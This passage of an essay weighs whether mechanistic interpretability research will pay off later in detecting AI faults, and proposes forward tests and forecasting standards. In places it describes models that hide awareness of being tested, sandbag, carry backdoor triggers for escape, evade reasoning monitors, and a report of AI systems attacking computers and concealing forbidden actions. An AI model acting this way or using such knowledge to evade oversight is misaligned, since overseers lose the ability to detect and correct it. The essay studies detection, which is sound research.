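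His argument has a problem with timing that the objections don't mention. Newton and Darwin had no deadline, but this research has to be useful before the models that make it necessary arrive. If nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for, nobody can foresee whether it will be useful by then. An appeal to unforeseeable uses therefore can't support the premise about timing.

The commenter on Gao's essay who wants people to judge a line of research by where ten years of effort could take it gives three reasons why ambitious work might still succeed before the deadline: some existing research programmes look reasonably promising, powerful AI may be more than a few years away, and AI could do much of the work. Each of these can turn out to be wrong, which makes this a better argument than an appeal to Newton. The ten-year standard is very lenient, though, because most lines of research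 could lead somewhere in ten years. A researcher using it would rarely have to give anything up.

### Steam engines, telephone lines and truth serum

People who favour patience like to compare neural networks with steam engines, which worked long before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the analysis that led to thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of heat. In modern terms, the efficiency $\eta$ of an engine running between a hot source at absolute temperature $T_h$ and a cold one at $T_c$ obeys

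$$\eta \le 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h},$$

whatever the engine's design. This is the kind of knowledge Gao hopes for, because it applies to engines that nobody has built yet.

The comparison with steam engines supports the patient side less than it seems to. In the century before Carnot, engineers had made the engines far better by methods that resemble today's trial and error with training data. Carnot also got his result by ignoring details such as valves and pistons, and a circuit that explains how one model finishes one kind of sentence describes that kind of detail. The theory took more than a hundred years to arrive, which mattered little to the people using the engines but would be far too late for Amodei's purposes.

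Marks used a different precedent in his August 2024 talk, which he ended with invented conversations between Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, and Cleo Craig, who ran its parent company AT&T. When asked to justify his work, Shannon first says it is interesting. In another version he lists uses of information theory within information theory, which Marks compares to justifying interpretability by how well it explains neural mechanisms. Marks prefers the answer that the theory solves a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve.

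A reader objected that Shannon's first answer was more correct. The reader said that information theory proved useful far outside telephones, and that its elegance was the best way to predict this. Marks disagreed, arguing that many elegant mathematical structures have no use, and that if a framework has gone a reasonable time without an application, its elegance is weak evidence that one will come. He conceded that after some number of applications, people learn less from one more than from the framework's elegance.

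Shannon's work is a fairly good example of research whose practical benefits came much later. In 1948 he proved how fast messages can cross a noisy line with almost no errors, but engineers did not design practical codes that came close to this limit until the 1990s. However, the telephone company had wanted clearer lines from the beginning, and engineers could always calculate how far a code fell short of the limit, whereas interpretability researchers have no such limit to measure against.

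Gao still thinks the field's feedback is good. Researchers can use weaker measures now and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. He thinks the main obstacle is social. Few people want to write a paper that explains a behaviour more rigorously, because it looks no more impressive than an earlier, looser explanation. He asks the field to value rigour more, which is sensible but doesn't settle how high a score would be enough to catch a lying model.

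Marks's least flattering comparison is with neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have long thought that their field could yield a strong truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, it has produced nothing that works better than alcohol. He accepts that their findings may be true, but they could still be far from the goal, and an outsider can't tell whether they need three more insights or three hundred. He therefore wants demonstrations on toy tasks, which give some idea of how far away the goal is.

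Marks warned that he knows nothing about biological neuroscience, and the comparison probably underestimates how fast interpretability research can progress. An interpretability researcher can record every activation in a model, change any part of it and run it again on the same input, which nobody can do with a living brain. But the brain doesn't change from one decade to the next, so slow work in neuroscience accumulates, whereas an interpretability researcher who spends five years on a model will finish long after its developers have replaced it.

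### Setting limits on curiosity

The DeepMind team treats the question of timing as a choice between exploring uncertain ideas and exploiting those that already work. A team can work on a hard idea for months without progress and then succeed, or it can fail and lose that time. The DeepMind team thinks that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great.

Google DeepMind's remedy is to limit the time spent on exploratory projects. Researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, stopping every few days to ask what they have found. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the end of the period, researchers have to show that their insight makes something possible on a measurable task, which they may choose after the fact. A researcher without such a result may extend the period once, preferably after talking to somebody outside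 the project.

The two-week limit applies to a single approach, so a researcher can spend years on a problem by trying a series of approaches. The team also allows more time for work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of network, and says that readers may treat the limit as a date for checking in. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. They concede that the most important insights might come from it, as their critics argue, and they want some of the field to continue with it. But they think the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards pragmatism, because most people in the field already prefer basic science. They find it hard to tell whether the field really is overcrowded with attempts at full reverse-engineering.

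Their best evidence is their own experience with SAEs, which they studied for much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt a model's activations while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but they didn't know how to interpret an imperfect score, and in the six months after the paper that had started the enthusiasm, they learned little about whether SAEs could do what they had hoped. They learned far more from the experiment on harmful intent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a similar pattern across the field, which received tens of millions of dollars after the first success in 2023. By 2025, different teams had reported different features for the same model, and researchers had given up on finding a single technique that would explain everything.

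This history supports testing early more than working in short bursts. Researchers lost time on SAEs because they chose a measure that couldn't reveal their mistake. With a different measure, they could have made better use of the same year on the same subject. Researchers can also test a ten-year project every few months.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, relies less on such tests. According to the DeepMind post, his team picks an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries every tool on it until they understand it. He finds measurable tasks useful for checking the final result but not much help before then. The DeepMind team calls Lindsey's team unusually successful and accepts that they can relax the rules, but doubts that most readers can.

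Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would have put much less into the field from the start. He wrote under DeepMind's post that he had been sceptical for years and had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" for letting one approach dominate for so long, and called the outcome, DeepMind giving up on full reverse-engineering, entirely foreseeable. The date of his list makes this more than hindsight, but the team also reports useful partial results from the same years, including the tools it now recommends. His complaint is strongest when read as saying that researchers who spent 2024 improving SAEs could have worked on something else.

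### Whether measured results crowd out understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who judge everything by measured results may drop the slow work that an early start is supposed to protect. It adds that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying model internals while competing with people who don't, so they make slower progress on the measured results and also do less science.

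The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they want to study to describe a set of activations in ordinary English, and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both copies are rewarded for how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. A description therefore has to contain real information about the activations, but nothing in the training directly rewards it for being true. The describing model could add a plausible claim that the activations don't support, and nobody can trace which part of the activations produced which part of the description. The essay therefore says that the tool fails as a way to understand the model, and that it may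 also fail as a safety measure because a monitor might report thoughts the model never had.

The complaint about understanding seems right, and Anthropic's researchers say much the same about their tool's limitations. The prediction about safety looks weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed their findings with independent methods. On an automated benchmark in which agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. They could succeed without the model's training data, which every team that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had. Anthropic ran these tests on its own tool, and one benchmark is limited evidence, but white-box methods failed to produce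 this sort of result in *AuditBench*.

The DeepMind team answers the general worry in the essay that measurement will crowd out understanding by counting a tested prediction as a measured result. Whether understanding is crowded out in practice depends on which projects people drop when they have to choose between usefulness and understanding. The natural language autoencoder suggests that they tend to choose usefulness, since it is among the field's more successful tools but explains nothing about mechanism.

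### What the main groups do now

Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities first, in December 2025, and cited the pace of AI progress as one reason. It said most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter now, which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated environments. The team can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, but it thinks powerful AI may plausibly come too soon to rely on it. Anyone who expects a longer wait therefore has less reason to follow the team's advice.

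Gao's defence of the ambitious aim appeared the same month. Readers often treat it as OpenAI's position, but Gao has said that it is only his personal opinion. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published after the release of GPT-6.2, lists three approaches: fixed tests for known faults, monitoring during training and real use, and AI agents that search for new kinds of misbehaviour. None of these reads a model's internals. OpenAI warns that a test environment that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

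The company has responded by continuing to make its tests more realistic. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. If these findings hold generally, tests can remain informative for some time after models start to recognise them, and white-box methods are less urgently needed than the experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested.

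OpenAI is still interested in the subject, however. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who claims that networks are easier to read than people thought. A company with enough money can wait and buy the results once they look ready, but only if others do the research in the meantime.

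Anthropic's change was the most striking because its interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of patient work aimed at fully understanding neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

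Lindsey's reasons concern events that have already happened. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its circumstances drove the decision, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability.

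Supporters of the early start can say that the problems expected later have arrived and that Anthropic has a team with years of practice to work on them. A sceptic can reply that the company set aside the goal of full understanding before reaching it, and that the tools it now uses most, such as steering vectors and written descriptions of activations, owe little to that goal. This second claim is hard to test, because researchers developed many of these tools while pursuing full understanding, and nobody knows how quickly a team without that experience could have built them. Amodei's hope that interpretability could reliably detect most problems by 2027 now depends on work planned over about the same period.

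Anthropic's team has kept doing some basic science on how models think and how their training generalises to new situations. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of always working up from the smallest components. Its work on methods includes an improved "lens", which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in October in *Circuits Updates* as a preliminary result. The original lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes in the activations there would change the output, then averages the estimates over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy estimates that distort the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. In the team's tests, it revealed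 the unstated intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. A monitor would need those steps if models stopped writing them down.

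## What evidence would confirm or refute a deferred payoff

Anthropic's improved lens reads out reasoning steps that a model doesn't write down. If it lost a comparison today with a monitor that reads the written reasoning, its defenders could reply that the monitor will stop working once models stop writing their reasoning. They may be right, but they could give the same reply after every later loss, since a more capable model is always still to come. Used that way, the reply would make their claim untestable, so a good result for the lens couldn't support it either.

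Marks's rule makes the claim of a deferred payoff harder to test, because it predicts a loss on visible faults whether or not the payoff is real. Defenders can fairly set those losses aside, but they should then say in advance which results would make them give up the claim.

### What to fix in advance

A testable version of the claim specifies the generation of models, the task, the baselines and their budget, and a deadline. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2028, on two successive flagship models from one developer, a team that can use the models' internals will find a share of the hidden faults at least 15 percentage points higher than a team limited to inputs and outputs. Both teams would have the same hours and computing power and would be allowed the same number of false alarms.

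If the prediction doesn't name a model generation, a defender could always say that the models weren't capable enough yet. If it doesn't name a task, she could point to whichever benchmark interpretability happened to win. If it doesn't fix a budget for the baselines, each side can blame a loss on the effort that went into the other side's methods.

Some defenders expect mechanistic understanding to pay off only after models pass a certain point, and they can't say when that will be. They can still set a deadline that starts when a model first meets a stated condition, for example that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning misses more than half of its sabotage attempts. If no model meets the condition for many years, that counts against the premise that simple methods will fail.

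Researchers need a task to test the claim because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. Researchers therefore can't check an explanation directly, but better performance on a task can serve as evidence instead. The faults that matter most don't exist yet, so the task has to be a proxy. Google DeepMind's team accepts a proxy task only if success on it would change researchers' minds about their progress towards the real goal. The team also warns that a proxy can stop tracking the goal as people optimise for it. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on strategic deception.

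Researchers can test the proxy as well as the methods. They could rank several detection methods on today's proxy task and again on the next model. If the order changes a lot, the proxy predicted little, and neither wins nor losses on it should much affect expectations about future models.

Marks has suggested several tasks on which ordinary methods should struggle. One is lie detection, where a tester has to decide whether the model believes a statement, including statements about itself that nobody can check independently. He thinks a well-written prompt asking the model to label the statement would have been a very strong baseline in the studies he knows of, so researchers need harder cases where this fails. Another task is to tell whether a model did badly on purpose. Adding a little random noise to its activations might disrupt a deliberate failure and raise its score, while a model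 that lacked the skill would not improve.

His most direct test of the worry about scheming concerns a model that misbehaves only when it has a chance to escape and believes that nobody is testing it. Testers may be able to write inputs that offer a chance to escape and inputs that look real, but none that do both. They could offer the chance and intervene on the model's internals to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can already train a model with a trigger like this and try the method on it.

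### A forward test, step by step

A forward test checks explanations on a model that didn't exist when researchers wrote them down. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers study a current model and record their explanations, with predictions about its successor. Someone who thinks that certain attention heads carry a user's doubt into a flattering answer might predict that the next model has a similar group. She would add that pushing against those heads will cut the number of flipped answers by at least a third, and that pushing as hard against random heads will cut it by less than a tenth.
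2. They give each prediction a probability.
3. They hand the explanations, code and trained tools to an outside group, which freezes them. The rules state how much refitting the new model will allow, such as two days to retrain a probe.
4. When the successor arrives, the outside group assembles a set of faults, some planted and some natural, and keeps the list secret.
5. Three teams search for the faults with equal time, computing power and help from AI. One has the model's internals and the frozen explanations, one has the internals without the explanations, and one has only inputs and outputs, including the written reasoning.
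6. The outside group scores every team and publishes all the results, including misses and false alarms.
7. Everyone repeats the exercise on the following generation.

The team that has the internals but not the explanations is there because a simple contest between interpretability and black-box methods can't show whether the early work mattered. Let $s_E$ be the success rate of the team with frozen explanations, $s_F$ that of the team starting fresh and $s_B$ that of the black-box team. Then

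$$s_E - s_B = (s_E - s_F) + (s_F - s_B).$$

If the three rates are 60%, 55% and 40%, looking inside the model adds 15 points and the old explanations add only 5, so a developer who had waited would have got most of the benefit. The fresh team should still be allowed to use any published general method, so that $s_E - s_F$ measures the value of old findings rather than old methods.

Small versions of this test would provide little evidence. Suppose one team finds 60% of the faults and another 45%, each working on its own random sample. With 20 faults per team, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 16 points, which is larger than the 15-point difference. With 100 faults per team, it falls to about 7 points. To show that an advantage has grown by 15 points from one generation to the next, with a standard error half that size, each team would need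 about 170 faults in each generation. Having the teams search for the same faults would reduce that number.

The test also needs a developer's cooperation, because most white-box methods require access to a model's weights and activations. Outside researchers could run a less demanding version on successive open models. They could also run the test retrospectively. The findings of a 2024 paper are already fixed, so anyone can check them on a model released in 2026. Researchers should draw the papers at random to avoid choosing findings already known to have held up.

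Jørgensen and Hansen took a similar precaution within a single model when they re-examined how well SAEs steer. They tuned their procedure for labelling SAE features on one layer and on posts from seven online forums, then tested it on an earlier layer and four forums they had not used for tuning.

### A test for each route

To test transfer, researchers would check whether the frozen findings hold in the new model. A finding passes if the model contains the predicted part, intervening on that part has at least the predicted effect, and the control interventions don't. The prediction also has to be one that a rival explanation would get wrong, as the dispute over superposition showed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* sets a similar standard, which is whether an insight holds across designs and scales "without requiring rediscovery". Testers should therefore compare the hours needed to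 confirm the old finding with the hours needed to work out the mechanism from scratch. If confirmation takes as long, the finding transferred but saved no work.

The training route depends on whether researchers can use an explanation to pick the better intervention before trying it. They could list five possible interventions for each of ten faults, then have one team choose using its explanation and another using only the data and the model's outputs. Trying all fifty would show which was best for each fault. Random choice would find the best option twice on average, and five or more times only about 3% of the time. The comparison with the second team matters more, because a sensible engineer doesn't choose at random.

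Counting exact hits would be too strict, since two interventions can be practically as good as each other. A fairer score is the regret,

$$r = m_{\text{chosen}} - m_{\text{best}},$$

where $m$ is the share of answers that are still misaligned after training. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment on insecure code, choosing the scored harmless examples instead of the persona vector would have cost 0.2 percentage points, while choosing the inoculation prompt would have cost 1.8. Each intervention would need several training runs so that noise doesn't decide which one is "best", and the score should also penalise damage to what the model was supposed to learn.

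*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, presents a result that points in this direction. If a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will work, researchers can choose a feature without trying them all. The work is preliminary and concerns steering, so someone would still have to show that the same connections help researchers choose between training methods.

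For detection, the standard is Marks's hope that ways of extracting secrets will work as well on stronger models as on weaker ones. If $w_g$ and $b_g$ are the success rates of white-box and black-box methods on generation $g$, the advantage is

$$d_g = w_g - b_g.$$

A deferred payoff predicts that the white-box advantage, $d_g$, will grow, but growth alone wouldn't confirm it. Suppose white-box methods find 50% of the faults today and black-box methods find 60%. If the rates for a later generation are 50% and 30%, the advantage has gone from −10 to +20 points and white-box methods have met Marks's standard. If the rates are 20% and 15%, the advantage has also grown, to +5 points, but developers would miss four in five faults even with the better method. The tougher secrecy training in *AuditBench* produced something closer to the second case, since the black-box tools lost most of their advantage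 and the white-box tools didn't improve.

### Which results would count

The table sorts possible results by what they would mean for a claim that somebody had specified in advance:

| Result on later models | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White-box success stays level while black-box success falls, over two generations | For | This is the pattern the detection claim predicts |
| Frozen findings hold where a rival explanation predicted otherwise | For | The old explanation was true and carried over |
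| Explanations lead to better training choices than reading the data does | For | The understanding changed a decision |
| Black-box methods keep finding the named faults | Against | The simple methods did not fail |
| White-box and black-box success fall together | Against | The internals offer no replacement |
| Frozen findings fail in one successor after another | Against | Little carries over except perhaps methods |
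| A team starting fresh matches the team with old explanations | Against starting early | Looking inside may help, but the earlier findings did not |
| Interpretability loses on a fault visible in outputs | Neither | Both sides expected it |
| Interpretability wins on a fault visible in outputs | Neither | It is an immediate payoff, not a deferred one |
| A model has none of the faults on the list | Neither | Nobody had anything to find |

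Success in fixing a visible fault would still be good news for interpretability, which would no longer need a later benefit to justify the work.

### An example of updating

No single test would settle the matter, but it can move a reader's belief by a definite amount. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose somebody gives the detection claim a 0.3 chance of being true. Call the claim $T$, and let $E$ be the event that the white-box advantage grows on the next generation. If the claim is true, $E$ has probability 0.6, because a real advantage might take longer to appear. If the claim is false, $E$ still has probability 0.15, because of noise or flaws in the test. If the advantage grows, Bayes' rule gives

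$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.15 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

and if it doesn't,

$$P(T \mid \text{not } E) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.85 \times 0.7} \approx 0.17.$$

Belief falls less when the advantage fails to grow than it rises when the advantage grows, because a defender can honestly say that one more generation might be needed, though this excuse gets weaker each time. If the results from two successive generations are otherwise independent, belief falls to about 0.09 when the advantage fails to grow on both and rises to about 0.87 when it grows on both.

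People who start far apart will still disagree after one test. A success would move a sceptic from a probability of 0.1 to 0.31 and an enthusiast from 0.6 to 0.86. Both would move in the same direction for the same reason, which can't happen if proponents keep answering that the payoff will come later.

The most important probability here is the 0.15 chance of a success when the claim is false. If it were 0.6, the same as when the claim is true, the result would not be evidence either way. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they wanted to add "a single rigorous data point" on the usefulness of SAEs. Rigour keeps the chance of a false success low, so a few such data points can together support a conclusion.

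### How a success can mislead

Selective publication raises that probability even if no one cheats. Suppose five groups run the test independently, and a group publishes only if it sees a growing advantage. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one publishes is almost 99%. If it is false, the chance is still $1 - 0.85^5$, or about 56%. A reader who knows this and sees a published success should raise their probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to only about 0.43, not 0.63. Journals and conferences add to the problem because they can accept an interpretability paper for a new method without a demonstrated use, and practical work often gets less credit. Registering each test before it starts would let readers count the tests that were never published.

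*AuditBench* acknowledges that planted faults probably favour white-box tools, so a white-box team could win every year on model organisms and still fail on a real product. One remedy is for each team to submit a sealed list of the faults it has found or suspects before a model's release. A year later, the outside group would compare the lists with the faults that users had discovered by then. This would miss any faults that users didn't notice, which are the worst ones, but none of the faults would be planted.

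Weak baselines have already made several results look better than they were. Marks changed his view after simple methods did well in several cases, including Anthropic's auditing game and the task he had designed for SHIFT. He concludes that such tasks were less impressive than they looked, so success on them is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. He also concludes that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought, and that the field as a whole is therefore a less important research direction.

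If planted faults or weak baselines raised the chance of a false success from 0.15 to 0.4, the same growing advantage would increase belief in a deferred payoff from 0.3 to only 0.39.

Poor tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. The original *AxBench* used one steering strength for all SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the features with human-written tags from forum posts, tried 20 strengths for each feature and got much better results, but prompting still beat steering. They note that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions, but accept that it matters for most practical purposes. A forward test should therefore give every method the same amount of tuning and let the black-box teams use whatever has become standard by then.

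### Forecasts people have already made

In May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long criticised the field for failing to help engineers, predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The paper came out later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a site where people bet play money, lists his ten forecasts. Only the first three came true:

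| Forecast for the paper | Probability, % | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99 | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95 | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through SAE features that beats methods such as LoRA | 20 | No |
| Harmful abilities missing from the SAE's training data vanish when it is in use | 20 | No |
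| A harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, found and fixed by hand | 25 | No |
| A new bug absent from that data, found and fixed by hand | 5 | No |
| An SAE flags unusual inputs because it rebuilds their activations badly | 15 | No |
| Training against deliberate disturbances to SAE features | 10 | No |
| Edits that researchers did not choose by looking at the features first | 5 | No |

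Amodei describes the best-known example of the second row in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Casper scored the paper by adding $1 - p$ for each forecast that came true and subtracting $p$ for each that didn't. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed. This score equals the three successes minus the 3.74 he had expected. The seven harder forecasts add up to one expected success. If those forecasts were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance that none would come true, so the shortfall is weak evidence about SAEs. His individual forecasts were good, but the first three concerned things that other papers had already done.

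Some readers thought Casper's list undervalued the paper's finding that SAEs still produced readable features in a much larger model. Outside researchers could not have run that experiment. It was arguably the paper's most relevant result for the deferred payoff, since it concerned whether a method transfers. Another reader asked why turning features up and down didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen its edits from the features it happened to find and hadn't compared them with other ways of editing a model. He wanted an experiment that began with a list of edits chosen in advance.

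The Manifold question was whether at least eight of the ten would happen publicly by 26 May 2025, on any model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator presumed that they hadn't, invited objections and settled it as "no" a week after the deadline. The test was specific but very hard to pass. With three already done, a "yes" required five of the seven that Casper had rated at 25% or less, so "no" was likely even if SAEs were making good progress.

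Casper made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and this time every one required SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. He gave a 60% chance that the paper would find and fix a harmful behaviour as well as fine-tuning could. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that "the next paper" was a fragile thing to forecast, because it depends on which results a team decides to publish together. He said his team might equally publish a negative result, and recommended forecasting what would happen by a given date instead. The following March, his colleagues published the failed prediction about harmful intent.

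Around the same time, forecasters on Metaculus, another prediction site, gave SAEs a 63% chance of beating baselines on a practical task within a year. Casper called this surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher figure. SAEs failed to beat baselines in the main comparisons published over the next few months, so even Casper, a prominent critic, had probably been too hopeful.

Amodei's 2025 essay describes Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Missing the 2027 goal would not refute that bet. He separated the two in advance, so this isn't an excuse made up afterwards, but it may take until 2035 to show that the bet failed.

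At the end of 2026, the published evidence falls well short of the goal. In *AuditBench*, an investigator with white-box tools failed more than half the time even on the easiest models. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have since done better on one benchmark and in an audit of one of the company's own models, but the goal covers "most model problems", which is far broader. Anthropic's unpublished tools may also be better than its published ones.

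The goal is also too vague to score exactly. The essay doesn't define "reliably" or "most", and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. A testable version could require that, for more than half of the faults on a list that outsiders drew up, Anthropic's tools catch at least 90% of instances, with a limit on false alarms. Amodei's essay gives some measures of progress, such as the more than 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found about 3% at most. These figures don't show how many faults the tools would catch.

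### Whether actionability is a fair standard

Long-range forecasts give funders little to go on in the meantime. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by researchers at a dozen institutions, offers a standard that funders could apply to a paper as soon as it appears. The position paper defines an actionable insight as one that leads people towards some goal outside interpretability through a decision they would not have made otherwise. It then grades work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a paper states the action, from "could inform safety research" to an exact specification. Validation is how good the evidence is that the action helps, from an untested hypothesis to a systematic evaluation.

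The researchers propose this standard because most of the field scores low by it. Their argument draws partly on a 2025 workshop on actionability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. They also point to a 2024 study, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mainly for their ideas, and that most citations don't credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

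Yet some of their own examples are deferred payoffs. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described one of the main components of a language model as a memory that stores facts under keys. Their paper recommended no particular action, so it would have scored low on both scales. Within about a year, other researchers were using the idea to edit individual facts in a model without retraining it. The discovery of induction heads, published in 2021 and 2022, influenced the design of Mamba, which belongs to a different type of network that had lacked a comparable mechanism. Researchers studying AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, extracted concepts that could teach grandmasters something new.

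These cases show that explanations can pay off later, and on systems that didn't exist when researchers wrote them down. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers picked them as successes. The payoffs also arrived within a few years and mostly made AI more capable or taught people something, whereas the deferred-payoff argument needs a payoff in safety. The position paper counts better performance as a benefit but acknowledges that some safety researchers see it as a risk.

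The standard's requirement to beat prompting and fine-tuning is unfair to work aimed at faults that nobody can yet see, because Marks's rule predicts that such work will lose on today's tasks. The requirement that findings generalise across models is fair to such work, because researchers can check it now and it bears on the premise that most limited the chance of a payoff in the worked example. The paper's criterion that an explanation correctly identify the parts that cause a behaviour helps test whether the explanation is true.

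The researchers say that not all work has to be actionable immediately, and they call exploratory work imperative for the field. They don't disagree with David Bau, who defends curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. But their scales can't be used to distinguish a paper like Geva's from one that will never prove useful, since both start with low scores on concreteness and validation.

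Funders could grade a claim of deferred payoff on concreteness immediately and on validation later. The team would have to name at the outset the action its explanation should make possible, the models on which it should work, and the baseline it should beat. It would also choose a date by which to validate the claim. If it missed that date, it could set a new one, and anyone deciding whether to renew the funding could see how many dates it had already missed.
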